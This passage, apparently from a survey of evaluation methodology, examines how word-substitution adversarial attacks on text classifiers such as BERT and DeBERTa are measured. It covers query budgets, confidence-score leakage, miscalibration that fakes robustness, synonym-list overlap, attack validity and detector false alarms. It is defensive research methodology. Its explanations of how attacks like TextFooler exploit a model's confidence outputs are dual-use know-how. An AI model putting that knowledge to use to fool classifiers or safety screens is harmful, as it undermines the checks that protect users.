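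The average number of queries is uninformative for some of these attacks. LeapAttack and LBA use only the classifier's predicted label, not its confidence scores. They replace words at random until the label changes, then search for an altered text closer to the original. LBA continues until it has used its whole query budget, so its query count equals that budget. Extra queries mainly bring the text closer to the original. On AG News, LeapAttack's success rate rose from 78.0% with 100 queries to 87.7% with 300, while the share of changed words fell from 31.8% to 15.8%. For such attacks, the perturbation rate at each budget is more informative than the query count.

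As with the perturbation cap, a single run of an attack like TextFooler is enough to plot success against the query budget if researchers record how many queries each success took. PivotAttack needs a separate run for each budget because it reserves a share of the budget for finding the most important words and would search differently with more queries.

A curve of success rate against query limit also shows whether a defense stops an attack or only slows it. Suppose an attack can flip 80% of a model's correct answers with 200 queries each, and a defense raises the number needed to 400. The defense cuts the success rate from 80% to zero if the attacker is limited to 300 queries per example, but makes no difference if the limit is 500. The defense's value therefore depends on how many queries a real attacker could make.

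## Recording what the attacker can see

Under the same attack, perturbation cap and query budget, one classifier can score as more robust than another just because its output gives the attack less information. TextFooler and similar greedy attacks use the victim model's confidence scores to rank the words and then to decide which replacements to keep.

Suppose a model misclassifies a review only after two replacements. The first lowers its confidence in "positive" from 97% to 88%, and the second lowers it to 38%. An attack that receives these scores keeps the first replacement and then finds the second. If the model instead returns 100% until its answer changes, the first replacement appears to have no effect, so the attack discards it and never tries the pair. The evaluation then counts the review as robust, even though the model would misclassify the version with both replacements.

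The ranking suffers as well, and TextFooler is far weaker without it, as the control experiment by Jin and colleagues showed.

### Votes and averaged scores

SAFER and RanMASK each combine the model's predictions for many altered copies of a text. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, distinguish two ways to combine predictions. One is to add up or average the raw scores the network gives each category before converting them to percentages. The other is a majority vote, in which each prediction counts as one vote for its top category. With voting, the attacker sees vote shares instead of confidence scores.

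Suppose a defense makes 100 copies of a review, and the model assigns each a 97% probability of being positive. If a replacement lowers this to 88% on every copy, the average probability drops, but the vote is still 100 to 0.

Li and colleagues used averaging throughout the main tables of the TextDefender benchmark and tested voting separately. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, the paper that describes RanMASK, made the same comparison. These are the robust accuracies on AG News under TextFooler:

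| Defense | Benchmark, averaged | Benchmark, voted | Zeng and colleagues, averaged | Zeng and colleagues, voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | – | 5.6% | – |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% | 47.3% | 51.9% |

In the benchmark, voting adds about 47 points for SAFER and for RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden, but only 10 points for RanMASK with 90% hidden. The gain depends on how much the copies disagree. With 5% of the words hidden, the copies almost always get the same answer because they are nearly identical, so a small change to the text rarely moves a vote. With 90% hidden, each copy keeps different words, and the vote shares shift more gradually.

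Zeng and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when all the predictions fall in one category and grows as they spread out. At the start of an attack, the average entropy was 0.006 for SAFER, 0.025 for RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden and 0.587 with 90% hidden. If these figures describe votes by 100 copies, SAFER's vote must have been unanimous on at least roughly nine out of ten news items, because even one differing vote gives an entropy of at least 0.056.

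Voting can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong settings. Hiding 5% of the words looks better than hiding 90% in the voted figures, but worse in the averaged figures. Certification also favors hiding 90%. The number of changed words that Zeng and colleagues could certify was five with 90% hidden and close to zero with 5% hidden. They warn that someone who used only voting might "come to wrong conclusions".

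A different defense shows the same effect. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that adds random noise inside the network and hides the words that most influence its prediction. With BERT, switching from averaged scores to votes raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 56.4% to 77.2% on IMDB and from 63.2% to 85.4% on AG News. The gains with RoBERTa were smaller, at 8.5 and 12.0 points.

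Voting does not always raise robust accuracy. On IMDB, Zeng and colleagues found that RanMASK had a robust accuracy under TextFooler of 23.5% with averaged scores and 18.0% with votes. Apart from the success rates, every percentage in their table is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of only about 200 reviews, so the gap could be due to chance.

### What a deployed system returns

Li and colleagues recommend averaging scores in research meant to show that a defense works. They argue that comparing voting defenses with others may be unfair, because the literature lacked effective ways to attack a vote. Zeng and colleagues give the same advice but expect voting to help real applications considerably. Moon and colleagues averaged scores in their main experiments for a fair comparison, but they also call voting a practical defense against attacks that need confidence scores.

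The practical argument has some force, because the operator of a website decides what the classifier returns, and TextFooler does badly against a classifier that returns only votes. But an attacker can switch to a method that needs only the predicted category, such as LeapAttack or LBA. A low success rate for TextFooler is weak evidence of how the system would fare against those methods.

The fair baseline for a voting system is an undefended classifier that also hides its confidence scores, since any operator can hide them without adopting a defense. Comparing voted SAFER with a BERT model that reveals its scores gives SAFER credit for hiding scores, which BERT's operator could also do.

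Voting can still add some real robustness. Devvrit and colleagues combined three image classifiers, each trained with a different defense, and gave the attacker full access to all three. Robust accuracy was 51.9% when they summed the classifiers' scores. Voting raised it to 57.4% under the strongest of several attacks, including some they had designed for votes. One of the attacks designed for votes finds the classifier that is least sure of its correct answer at each step and alters the image to fool that classifier.

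Summing did worse than voting because one classifier's very confident wrong answer could decide the sum, but would count as only one of three votes. On images made to fool the summed scores, two of the classifiers were right about 66% of the time and the third only 48.8%. The 5.5-point gain from voting comes from combining different models, so it may not apply when one model classifies many copies of a text. It is also far smaller than the 47 points that voting appeared to add in the text benchmark.

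Averaging also has a drawback, because it changes the defense. *SAFER* (2020) defines the model's answer as the category it is most likely to predict when words are randomly replaced, which amounts to a vote. The proof of robustness applies to that answer, whereas averaging produces a slightly different classifier. *CluCERT* (2025), a certified defense for large language models, defines its answer the same way, so the issue is still current.

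### Hiding the signal with extreme confidence

A defense doesn't need copies or votes to mislead an attack. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, did it by changing one number in an ordinary classifier. A network computes a raw score l for each category and converts the scores to percentages with the softmax function:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

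P(c) is the confidence in category c, and the sum runs over all categories. T is the temperature, normally 1. A temperature below 1 pushes the highest confidence toward 100%, and one above 1 pushes all categories toward equal confidence. Changing the temperature never changes the predicted category, because dividing every score by the same positive number keeps the scores in the same order.

The table applies the formula to the review from the start of this section. The raw score for "negative" stays at 0, and the last three columns give the confidence in "positive".

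| Text | Raw score for "positive" | T = 1 | T = 0.05 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 97.1% | 100% | 50.9% |
| One replacement | 2.0 | 88.1% | 100% | 50.5% |
| Two replacements | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0.005% | 49.9% |

At a temperature of 0.05, the first two confidences are so close to 100% that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1, so the attack cannot detect that the first replacement helped. At a temperature of 100, the differences between confidences are small but still measurable, and only much higher temperatures would hide them.

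Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, with short film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. The undefended model had 89.0% clean accuracy and 17.8% robust accuracy under TextFooler. A very low temperature raised robust accuracy to 54.4%. The change in temperature did not alter the model's predicted label for any possible text, so its worst-case accuracy cannot have changed.

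The effect was similar under PWWS, where robust accuracy rose from 20.4% to 59.3%, and DeepWordBug, where it rose from 20.1% to 65.6%. Under BAE, it rose only from 31.4% to 37.7%. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%, which is higher than SAFER's 78.6% with voting, although the base models and attack settings differ.

To see what had gone wrong, Raina and colleagues compared the word rankings that the attacks computed for the normal and overconfident models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, so the attacks often started with the wrong words.

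### The recalibration test

Raina and colleagues undo the effect by calibrating the model, adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right. Using labeled texts that the model was not trained on, they choose the temperature that minimizes the average of −log P(correct category), which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. They then run the attack on the model with its scores divided by that temperature, and test the resulting texts on the original model. Because dividing by the temperature never changes the model's answer, any text that fools the recalibrated model also fools the original.

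The overconfident model's robust accuracy under TextFooler returned to 17.8%, the same as the undefended model's. Under the other three attacks, it returned to within about 1.5 points of the undefended model's robust accuracy.

Training can accidentally produce the same overconfidence as a low temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed this with DDi-AT, a 2023 training method from image recognition that they adapted to text. The DDi-AT model's average confidence on unaltered reviews was 99.97%, compared with 97.1% for the ordinary model. They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalization, which rescales every training update to the same size. When they added this step to other training methods, those models became overconfident too. The table shows robust accuracy under TextFooler.

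| Training | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalization | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, with gradient normalization | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% |

PGD is a version of the PGD-K method in the TextDefender benchmark. Without recalibration, a paper could have reported that PGD with gradient normalization more than tripled robust accuracy, when it actually gave no improvement.

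ASCC with gradient normalization appears to follow the same pattern, falling from 54.3% to 15.1%, but the PGD and DDi-AT results are better evidence. The recalibrated figures for ASCC with gradient normalization match those of ordinary ASCC to the second decimal under all four attacks, including the margins of error, so one row may have been copied from the other.

Calibration works less well for a model with extremely low confidence. A very high temperature raised robust accuracy under TextFooler only to 21.0%, but it was still 21.9% after calibration. Raina and colleagues also searched for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, which brought robust accuracy back to 17.8%. The search takes much longer because each temperature requires another attack run. They recommend simple calibration as the minimum for any robustness evaluation.

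The test requires the raw scores, or confidences with enough decimal places to reconstruct them. In a two-category model, the difference between the raw scores is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the confidence in one category. If the system has rounded p to 100%, the difference can't be recovered. Researchers testing their own model have the raw scores, but an outside attacker may not.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated or disputed these experiments, but two papers from 2025 bear on them indirectly. *Guarding the Meaning* trains guard models, the classifiers that screen what chatbots receive and produce, to respond consistently to rewordings. The training brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy, about as much as adjusting the temperature did, so training for robustness need not make a model overconfident.

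*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" for image classifiers trained at high temperatures. The attacks use the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input. Extreme confidence makes those gradients nearly useless, so such a gain is convincing only if it persists after recalibration. Raina and colleagues found that some of the benefit did persist in text classifiers trained at a high temperature. DeBERTa trained at a temperature of 200 had a robust accuracy of 26.8% under TextFooler after recalibration, compared with 18.8% when trained at a temperature of 1.

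### Training on the attacker's synonyms

A defense can also score well because the defender knows too much about the attack. SAFER, DNE and ASCC all use a list of synonyms during training. SAFER swaps the synonyms into the training texts, while DNE and ASCC mix the synonyms' word vectors. If the attacker uses the same list, the model has already been trained on the replacements used in the test.

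Li and colleagues measured the effect by training each defense with and without the attacker's list. These are the robust accuracies on AG News under TextFooler, with averaged scores for the ensemble methods:

| Defense | Different list | Attacker's list | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 14.8 points |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 16.2 points |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 10.8 points |

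Undefended BERT had 19.1% robust accuracy in the same test. For all three defenses, sharing the list at least doubled the improvement over BERT. Li and colleagues advise researchers to assume that the defender has no access to the list.

The attacker's and defender's synonym lists were separate but not independent. The attacker's list came from word vectors adjusted to keep synonyms close together, and the defender's came from ordinary GloVe vectors. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words, 73% of the defender's synonyms were also on the attacker's list. The gains in the table may therefore understate the difference between full knowledge of the attacker's synonyms and none. The paper is inconsistent about the source of the attacker's synonyms, which an earlier passage describes as neighbors among GloVe vectors.

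A shared synonym list may also have inflated the benchmark's voting result for SAFER. The result may come from the paper by Zeng and colleagues, where SAFER used TextFooler's synonyms. Both papers report 78.6% robust accuracy and a 17.6% success rate for SAFER, their figures for RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden also match, and they share several authors. Dividing SAFER's robust accuracy by one minus its success rate also gives a clean accuracy of 95.4%, which Zeng and colleagues report, whereas the benchmark reports 94.3%.

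If the benchmark reused those runs, the rise from 31.8% to 78.6% reflects both voting and a shared synonym list. The attack settings probably differed too, since undefended BERT kept only 5.6% accuracy in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. Voting still had a large effect in their own comparison, where SAFER had the attacker's synonyms both with and without voting, and its accuracy rose from 26.1% to 78.6% with voting. RanMASK needs no synonym list, so a shared list cannot explain its rise.

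Training directly on an attack's output gives a similar advantage. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on texts that DeepWordBug had altered. Robust accuracy on the film reviews rose by 17.3 points under DeepWordBug, but only by 3.4 to 5.7 points under the three attacks not used in training. Testing this model only with DeepWordBug would greatly overstate its robustness to other attacks.

### Testing with borrowed texts

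A transfer attack is another way to find out whether a defense has misled an attack. The attacker creates texts that fool an undefended model, then sends them to the defended one, so the defended model's scores can't affect the search. Raina and colleagues tried this on DDi-AT, with texts made to fool the ordinary DeBERTa model. The table gives DDi-AT's robust accuracy.

| Attack | Direct attack | Borrowed texts | Direct attack after recalibration |
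|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.5% | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| PWWS | 61.1% | 50.0% | 23.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.9% |
| BAE | 39.2% | 48.9% | 31.8% |

An attack that can query the defended model should do better than one that cannot. With TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, the querying attack did worse than the transfer attack, a strong sign that the model's scores were misleading it. But the transfer attack revealed only a small part of the problem. With TextFooler, it lowered robust accuracy by four points, while recalibration lowered it by 38. With BAE, the transfer attack did not reveal the problem. A defense's robust accuracy may therefore still result from a misled attack even when the transfer attack does badly.

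An attack that uses only the predicted category is a useful further test. Changing the temperature does not affect it, because the predicted category stays the same. Testers can also run the attack against a voting system exactly as an operator would deploy it.

Researchers could apply the idea behind recalibration to voting as well, by using the averaged scores to guide the attack and then testing each altered text on the version that votes. This would give the attack a usable signal without changing the defense being tested. Some texts that fool the averaged version would fail against the vote, so a low success rate would still not prove that the defense is robust.

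Defenses that add randomness need one more check, because a text can fool them once and fail the next time. When Moon and colleagues ran their model 1,000 more times on altered texts that had fooled it, it classified most of them correctly in every run. An attack success rate based on one answer per text can therefore be too high for such a model, even if the attack had good guidance.

Readers can't interpret any of these tests unless the paper describes the access it gave the attacker and the defender. The attacker's access depends on whether the model returned a category, vote shares, confidence scores or raw scores, and on how many copies it combined. The defender's depends on whose synonyms the training used and whether it included texts generated by the attack used in the test. "SAFER has 78.6% robust accuracy on AG News" leaves all of this out. "SAFER has 31.8% robust accuracy on AG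 News under TextFooler, with averaged scores from 100 copies and a synonym list that partly overlaps the attacker's" would be more informative.

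## Counting only valid attacks and charging for false alarms

Some attacks change a text's meaning, so the classifier is right to change its answer. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One pair consists of "Vrenna looked it and smiled" and a statement that she wore a pleased expression. When the BAE attack replaced "smiled" with "shuddered", a DeBERTa model changed its answer from "implies" to "contradicts". Attack software records this as a success, although both answers were correct.

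Counting such cases inflates the attack success rate and makes an undefended model look weaker than it is. Suppose 216 of the 540 successes in the invented run of 1,000 texts were of this kind. The attack would then have produced only 324 real errors, and its success rate would be 324/900 = 36% instead of 60%.

The mistake also exaggerates the gain from a defense. If a defense halves the number of flipped answers and the share that is invalid stays the same, the usual success rate falls 30 points, from 60% to 30%, while the rate for valid attacks falls only 18, from 36% to 18%. The distortion is worse if the defense mainly makes the model ignore changes. A model that still answered "implies" after the change to "shuddered" would be wrong, but the evaluation would count it as robust.

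### Three conditions for a success

Gupta and colleagues require a successful attack to fool the model, keep the true label and get past a detector, a program that screens texts and rejects suspected attacks. Let C be the set of texts that the model first classified correctly. For a text X, F(X) is the model's answer, Y(X) the true label, A(X) the altered version and D(X) the detector's verdict. The usual success rate needs only the first condition, while the stricter one needs all three:

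stricter success rate = (number of texts in C with F(A(X)) ≠ Y(X), Y(A(X)) = Y(X) and D(A(X)) = "real") / |C|

A detector that rejects every text gives a perfect stricter success rate of 0%, but it also makes the classifier useless. The rate therefore has to appear together with the false-alarm rate, which Gupta and colleagues call the defense failure rate:

false-alarm rate = (number of genuine texts with D(X) = "attack") / (number of genuine texts)

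They tested 19 fine-tuned models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. They ran five attacks (TextFooler, BAE, TextBugger, PWWS and DeepWordBug) on 100 examples each from MNLI and AG News. GPT-4 supplied the true labels of the altered texts, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%. The detector was a BERT model trained to tell genuine examples from ones altered by TextFooler.

On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 94.9% under the usual definition to 6% under the stricter one. DeepWordBug had the smallest fall on MNLI, 51.5 points, and its success rate fell by 20.3 points on AG News. The false-alarm rate was 6.61% on MNLI and 0.83% on AG News.

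### Separating bad attacks from good detection

The fall to 6% occurred partly because some of TextFooler's altered texts were invalid and partly because the detector caught many of the others. To separate these causes, Gupta and colleagues also report how often the true label changed and how often the detector caught valid attacks. For three of the five attacks on MNLI, the label changed in about 40% of cases, averaged over the 19 models. The rate was higher for BAE and lower for DeepWordBug, so TextFooler must be one of the three. On AG News, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%.

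They give no breakdown for GPT2-XL, but the 40% average allows a rough estimate:

| Successes counted | Per 100 pairs first classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All changed answers | 95 |
| Only those that kept the true label | 55 to 60 |
| Only those that also passed the detector | 6 |

So invalid texts account for about 35 to 40 points of the drop, and the detector accounts for the other 49 to 54. The detector must have caught about 90% of the valid attacks.

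This split depends on removing the invalid texts first. If the detector ran first and caught invalid texts as often as valid ones, it would cut the success rate to about 10% by itself, and the label check would seem to matter little. The label check should come first, because a text is not an attack if the classifier's new answer is correct for it, whether or not a detector rejects it.

The 55% to 60% range is therefore the one to use when comparing TextFooler with other attacks on undefended models. The 6% figure is for GPT2-XL combined with a detector trained on TextFooler's output. The detector caught between 40% and 84% of valid examples from MNLI attacks it had not been trained on, except for BAE, whose examples evaded it more often.

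The printed formula for the detector's catch rate divides by all texts in C, but the results do not fit it. On AG News, the detector caught over 75% of the examples from every attack except BAE. If those percentages were shares of all texts in C, DeepWordBug's success rate would have fallen by at least 75 points, but it fell by 20.3. The researchers probably divided by the number of valid attacks, as their description in words suggests.

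The 6% could also underestimate what an attacker could achieve. All five attacks stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed, even if the altered text was invalid or the detector rejected it. An attacker who could query the whole system would treat a rejection as a failure and keep searching.

### What false alarms cost

When a detector rejects genuine texts, fewer of them get a correct answer. If clean accuracy is 90% and false alarms are equally likely for correctly and incorrectly classified texts, a false-alarm rate of 6.61% leaves 0.90 × (1 − 0.0661) = 84.1% of genuine texts both accepted and correct. This figure should be compared with the clean accuracy of a defense that never rejects texts.

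False alarms can also outnumber the attacks caught. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 incoming texts if a detector caught 90% of attacks and had the 6.61% false-alarm rate from MNLI.

| Share of texts that are attacks | Attacks caught | Genuine texts rejected | Genuine share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 33 | 7% |
| 10% | 90 | 59 | 40% |
| 1% | 9 | 65 | 88% |

The last column and the false-alarm rate are different quantities, but some papers give both the same name. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) defines the "false positive rate" as the share of flagged texts that are normal. Its averages of 21% and 26% cannot be compared with the 6.61% because they depend on how many attacks the test set contained.

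*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) has a similar problem with its "true positive rate", which it describes as the fraction of true attacks among the texts predicted to be attacks. That is normally called precision, while the true positive rate is usually the fraction of attacks that the detector catches. The paper fixes the false-alarm rate at 10% in all its experiments, so the detectors it tests can be compared with each other. But 10% is high, and the paper recommends stricter standards for later work.

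Making a detector less sensitive lowers its false-alarm rate, but it then misses more attacks. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports results at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. Depending on the attack and the false-alarm rate, its detector caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of altered IMDB reviews, and between 31.7% and 67.2% of altered SST-2 reviews. A single catch rate is therefore incomplete, as is an attack success rate measured at a single query budget.

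Detection performance also depends on the type of attack. The detector in *Alert-ME* (2023) had false-alarm rates of 0.6% to 5% and missed 3.6% to 13.6% of attacks. Its accuracy was above 90% for every attack except BAE, which was also the hardest attack for Gupta and colleagues' detector.

A false-alarm rate measured on clean text may not hold for genuine text that someone has edited. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this on nine detectors of AI-written text, each set to flag 1% of unedited human documents. Adding invisible zero-width characters to the documents raised the false-alarm rate to 62% for one detector and 98% for another, though several others were unaffected. Replacing words with synonyms left the rate at 1% or less for all nine. These percentages do not apply to detectors of word substitution attacks, which look for something different, but the same test would suit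 those detectors.

### Asking readers about meaning or about the label

Before Gupta and colleagues proposed their measure, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had proposed a "real" attack success rate based on human judgment. It involves no detector. Five people with native or near-native English rated up to 100 pairs of original and altered texts per attack. They scored from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that the two texts had similar meanings, and a pair passed if its average score was at least 2.5. The published figures fit this formula:

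real success rate = usual success rate × share of checked successes that passed

When only valid attacks were counted, TextFooler's attack success rate against a RoBERTa model fell from 96.4% to 41.5% on short film reviews, which corresponds to 43 of 100 pairs passing. On Yelp reviews, it fell from 90.5% to 7.2%, which corresponds to eight of 100. According to the abstract, up to 70% of altered texts should be discarded, but the Yelp result implies 92%.

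Gupta and colleagues ask whether the label survived, which is less demanding than asking whether the meaning did. A restaurant review that praises the soup instead of the service has a different meaning but is still positive. Other studies asked readers directly about sentiment and found that far more of TextFooler's texts were valid:

| Study | Texts | What had to stay the same | TextFooler's texts that passed |
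|---|---|---|---|
| Herel and colleagues | Yelp reviews | Meaning | 8% |
| Herel and colleagues | Short film reviews | Meaning | 43% |
| Gupta and colleagues | MNLI pairs | Label, judged by GPT-4 | about 60% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film and Yelp reviews | Sentiment | 85.9% |
| *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples* | IMDB reviews | Sentiment | 93% |

The 85.9% comes from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which surveyed 378 people about nine attacks. The IMDB figure comes from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, and may be slightly too favorable because the analysis left out texts whose average rating was exactly halfway between negative and positive. TextFooler's conventional success rate in that study was 99.4%, so requiring the sentiment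 to stay the same would lower it only to about 92%.

The task probably explains part of the difference between MNLI and the reviews. A long review contains many clues to its sentiment, while one word can decide whether a sentence contradicts another. A correction for invalid texts measured on one task therefore cannot be applied to another.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested unaltered texts as a control. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of these and to 71.86% of altered texts, so about 11 of the 28 points of disagreement on altered texts would have occurred without any attack. For TextFooler, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. For BAE, participants gave the dataset's label to only 55.4% of altered texts, which is close to guessing when there are two categories.

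The same correction might lower Gupta and colleagues' 40%, because they compare GPT-4's label for the altered text with the dataset's label for the original. In one of their MNLI examples, DeepWordBug only misspelled "bait" as "bjit", yet GPT-4 labeled the result "contradicts" where the dataset has "neither". In a news item about oil exports, BAE changed "a general strike" to "a massive strike", and GPT-4 labeled it "business" instead of "world". GPT-4's labels for the originals may well have differed from the dataset's too. Having GPT-4 label both versions would show which differences the attack caused.

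### Language models as judges of validity

Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to avoid recruiting and training annotators. One of the researchers checked it by labeling 100 altered texts for each of four combinations of dataset and attack:

| Dataset and attack | Texts with no clear label | GPT-4's agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, TextFooler | 35% | 80.0% |
| MNLI, DeepWordBug | 17% | 84.3% |
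| AG News, TextFooler | 12% | 98.9% |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | 4% | 95.8% |

On MNLI with TextFooler, the comparison covers only 65 texts, because the researcher found the other 35 incomprehensible or could not decide between two labels for them. The stricter success rate has no separate category for such texts, so one still counts as valid if GPT-4 happens to give it its original label.

GPT-4's errors can also make label changes look more common than they are. Suppose it misjudges a share e of texts in both directions, and the label truly changed in a share r of them. The measured share is then:

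measured share = r × (1 − e) + (1 − r) × e

With an error of 20%, a measured 40% corresponds to a true share of about 33%.

Small samples add further uncertainty. The 6% for TextFooler represents at most six MNLI pairs, and a repeat with a different 100 could plausibly give about 3% to 12%. For Herel and colleagues' 41.5%, the plausible range is roughly 33% to 51%. Samples of this size are enough to show that the usual success rates were far too high, but not to rank attacks that differ by a few points.

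Researchers still use language models as judges. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o classify altered texts and reported a "consistency rate", the share of texts for which its answer matched the true label. Multiplying the usual success rate by this share gives a label-preserving success rate, provided both cover the same attacks. Liang and colleagues instead evaluate their attack by success rate, perturbation rate and computed similarity, none of which shows whether the original label still applies.

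Computed similarity is a poor substitute for checking whether the label still holds. Herel and colleagues found that the encoder TextFooler uses gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.89 when "good" is replaced with "tasty". Encoders of this kind learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often appear in the same contexts.

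*AtomEval* (2026) measures how a validity check changes the success rates of attacks on fact-checking models. These attacks rewrite a claim so that the model misjudges it. In one case, the usual success rate was 41.07%. A similarity filter lowered it only to 40.27%, while AtomEval's validity check lowered it to 2.13%. The check can also reverse the ranking of the language models that write the attacks. In one type of attack on BERT, rewrites by Mistral-7B had a usual success rate of 90.03% but a valid success rate of 15.11%, while rewrites by GPT-4.1 had a valid success rate of 51.66%.

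Human readers also rated another fact-checking attack poorly, although it had done well in automatic evaluation. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that they judged 7% of the attack's altered texts to have kept the original meaning, 63% to have changed it and 30% to be nonsense.

Researchers need to check a language model judge on the kind of text it will evaluate, especially since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found such judges little better than chance at evaluating attacks on chatbots. To limit human labeling, they can have the model judge a large sample and people judge a small one. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of AI-text detection, audited 2,000 pairs of original and rewritten texts with automatic scores, including GPT-4o ratings, and had three people annotate 300 pairs. If people and the model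 judge some of the same texts, researchers can estimate the model's error rate and use it to correct the results from the large sample.

Human checks need not be expensive either. The crowdworkers who rated the IMDB reviews received £1.50 for 30 texts, or five pence per rating. At that price, three sentiment ratings for each of 1,000 altered reviews would cost £150, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

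## Deciding whether two published figures can be compared

A reader holding two papers with different robustness figures can work through five steps:

1. Convert both figures to the same rate, such as robust accuracy over all tested texts.
2. Check that both papers used the same dataset and drew their texts from it in the same way.
3. Compare the attacks and their limits: the perturbation cap, the candidate set, the similarity thresholds and the query budget.
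4. Compare what the attacker could see and what the defender knew about the attack.
5. Work out whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce.

The test for chance comes last because a gap too large to be chance could come from either a better model or a weaker attack. For example, undefended BERT's robust accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 12.5% in tests by Jin and colleagues and 19.1% in tests by Li and colleagues. That gap is about twice what chance would explain. But only Li and colleagues capped the number of words the attack could change, so the comparison fails at the third step, and the gap isn't evidence that their model was more robust.

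### Which mismatches arithmetic can repair

Arithmetic can correct for a difference in denominators, but most other mismatches need a new experiment. For example, one paper may report a 60% attack success rate and another 40% robust accuracy. If the first paper's clean accuracy on the attacked sample was 90%, its robust accuracy was 0.90 × (1 − 0.60), or 36%.

| What differs between the papers | What would repair it |
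|---|---|
| Success rate or robust accuracy | Arithmetic, using clean accuracy on the attacked sample |
| Skipped texts counted or left out | Arithmetic, using the same figure |
| Invalid texts counted or left out | New labels for the saved altered texts |
| Perturbation cap or query budget | A new run, or a record of what each success used |
| Candidate set or similarity thresholds | A new run |
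| Votes, confidence scores or labels only | A new run |
| Attacker's synonyms used in training | Retraining the model, then a new run |

The record in the fourth row helps only with greedy attacks, and only for working out results under a tighter limit.

A mismatch is harmless if it works against the paper with the better result. Suppose one defense keeps 50% robust accuracy under a 30% cap, and another keeps 40% under a 10% cap, with everything else equal. Raising the second defense's cap to 30% could not raise its robust accuracy above 40%, so the first defense is better. If the caps were swapped, the figures would not show which defense was better.

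### How large a gap chance can produce

Measured robust accuracy depends partly on which texts the researchers happened to draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from a much larger population and recommends printing a standard error beside every score. For a rate p measured on n texts:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

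If researchers drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rate for the whole population.

In the TextDefender benchmark, adversarial data augmentation has 38.6% robust accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, and RanMASK has 37.9%. For 38.6% on 1,000 texts, the interval is about ±3 points, or 35.6% to 41.6%. The gap between two separately measured rates has its own standard error:

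standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Here the gap is 0.7 points, with an interval of ±4.3, so data augmentation could be anywhere from 5.0 points ahead of RanMASK to 3.6 points behind it. RanMASK does slightly better on attack success rate, where lower is better, with 58.7% against 58.9% for data augmentation. These figures therefore don't show which defense is better.

The table gives the margins for rates near 50%, where they are widest.

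| Texts in each sample | Margin for one rate | Smallest significant gap between two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | 1.4 points |

Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the gap between the rates is significant. With 1,000 texts each, rates of 48% and 53% have overlapping intervals, but the 5-point gap exceeds the 4.4 points needed for significance. For a success rate, n is the number of texts attacked, so skipped texts don't count. Running three attacks on the same 1,000 texts doesn't raise n to 3,000, because the three results for each text are related. Miller found that ignoring this kind of relationship can make a standard error a third of its correct size.

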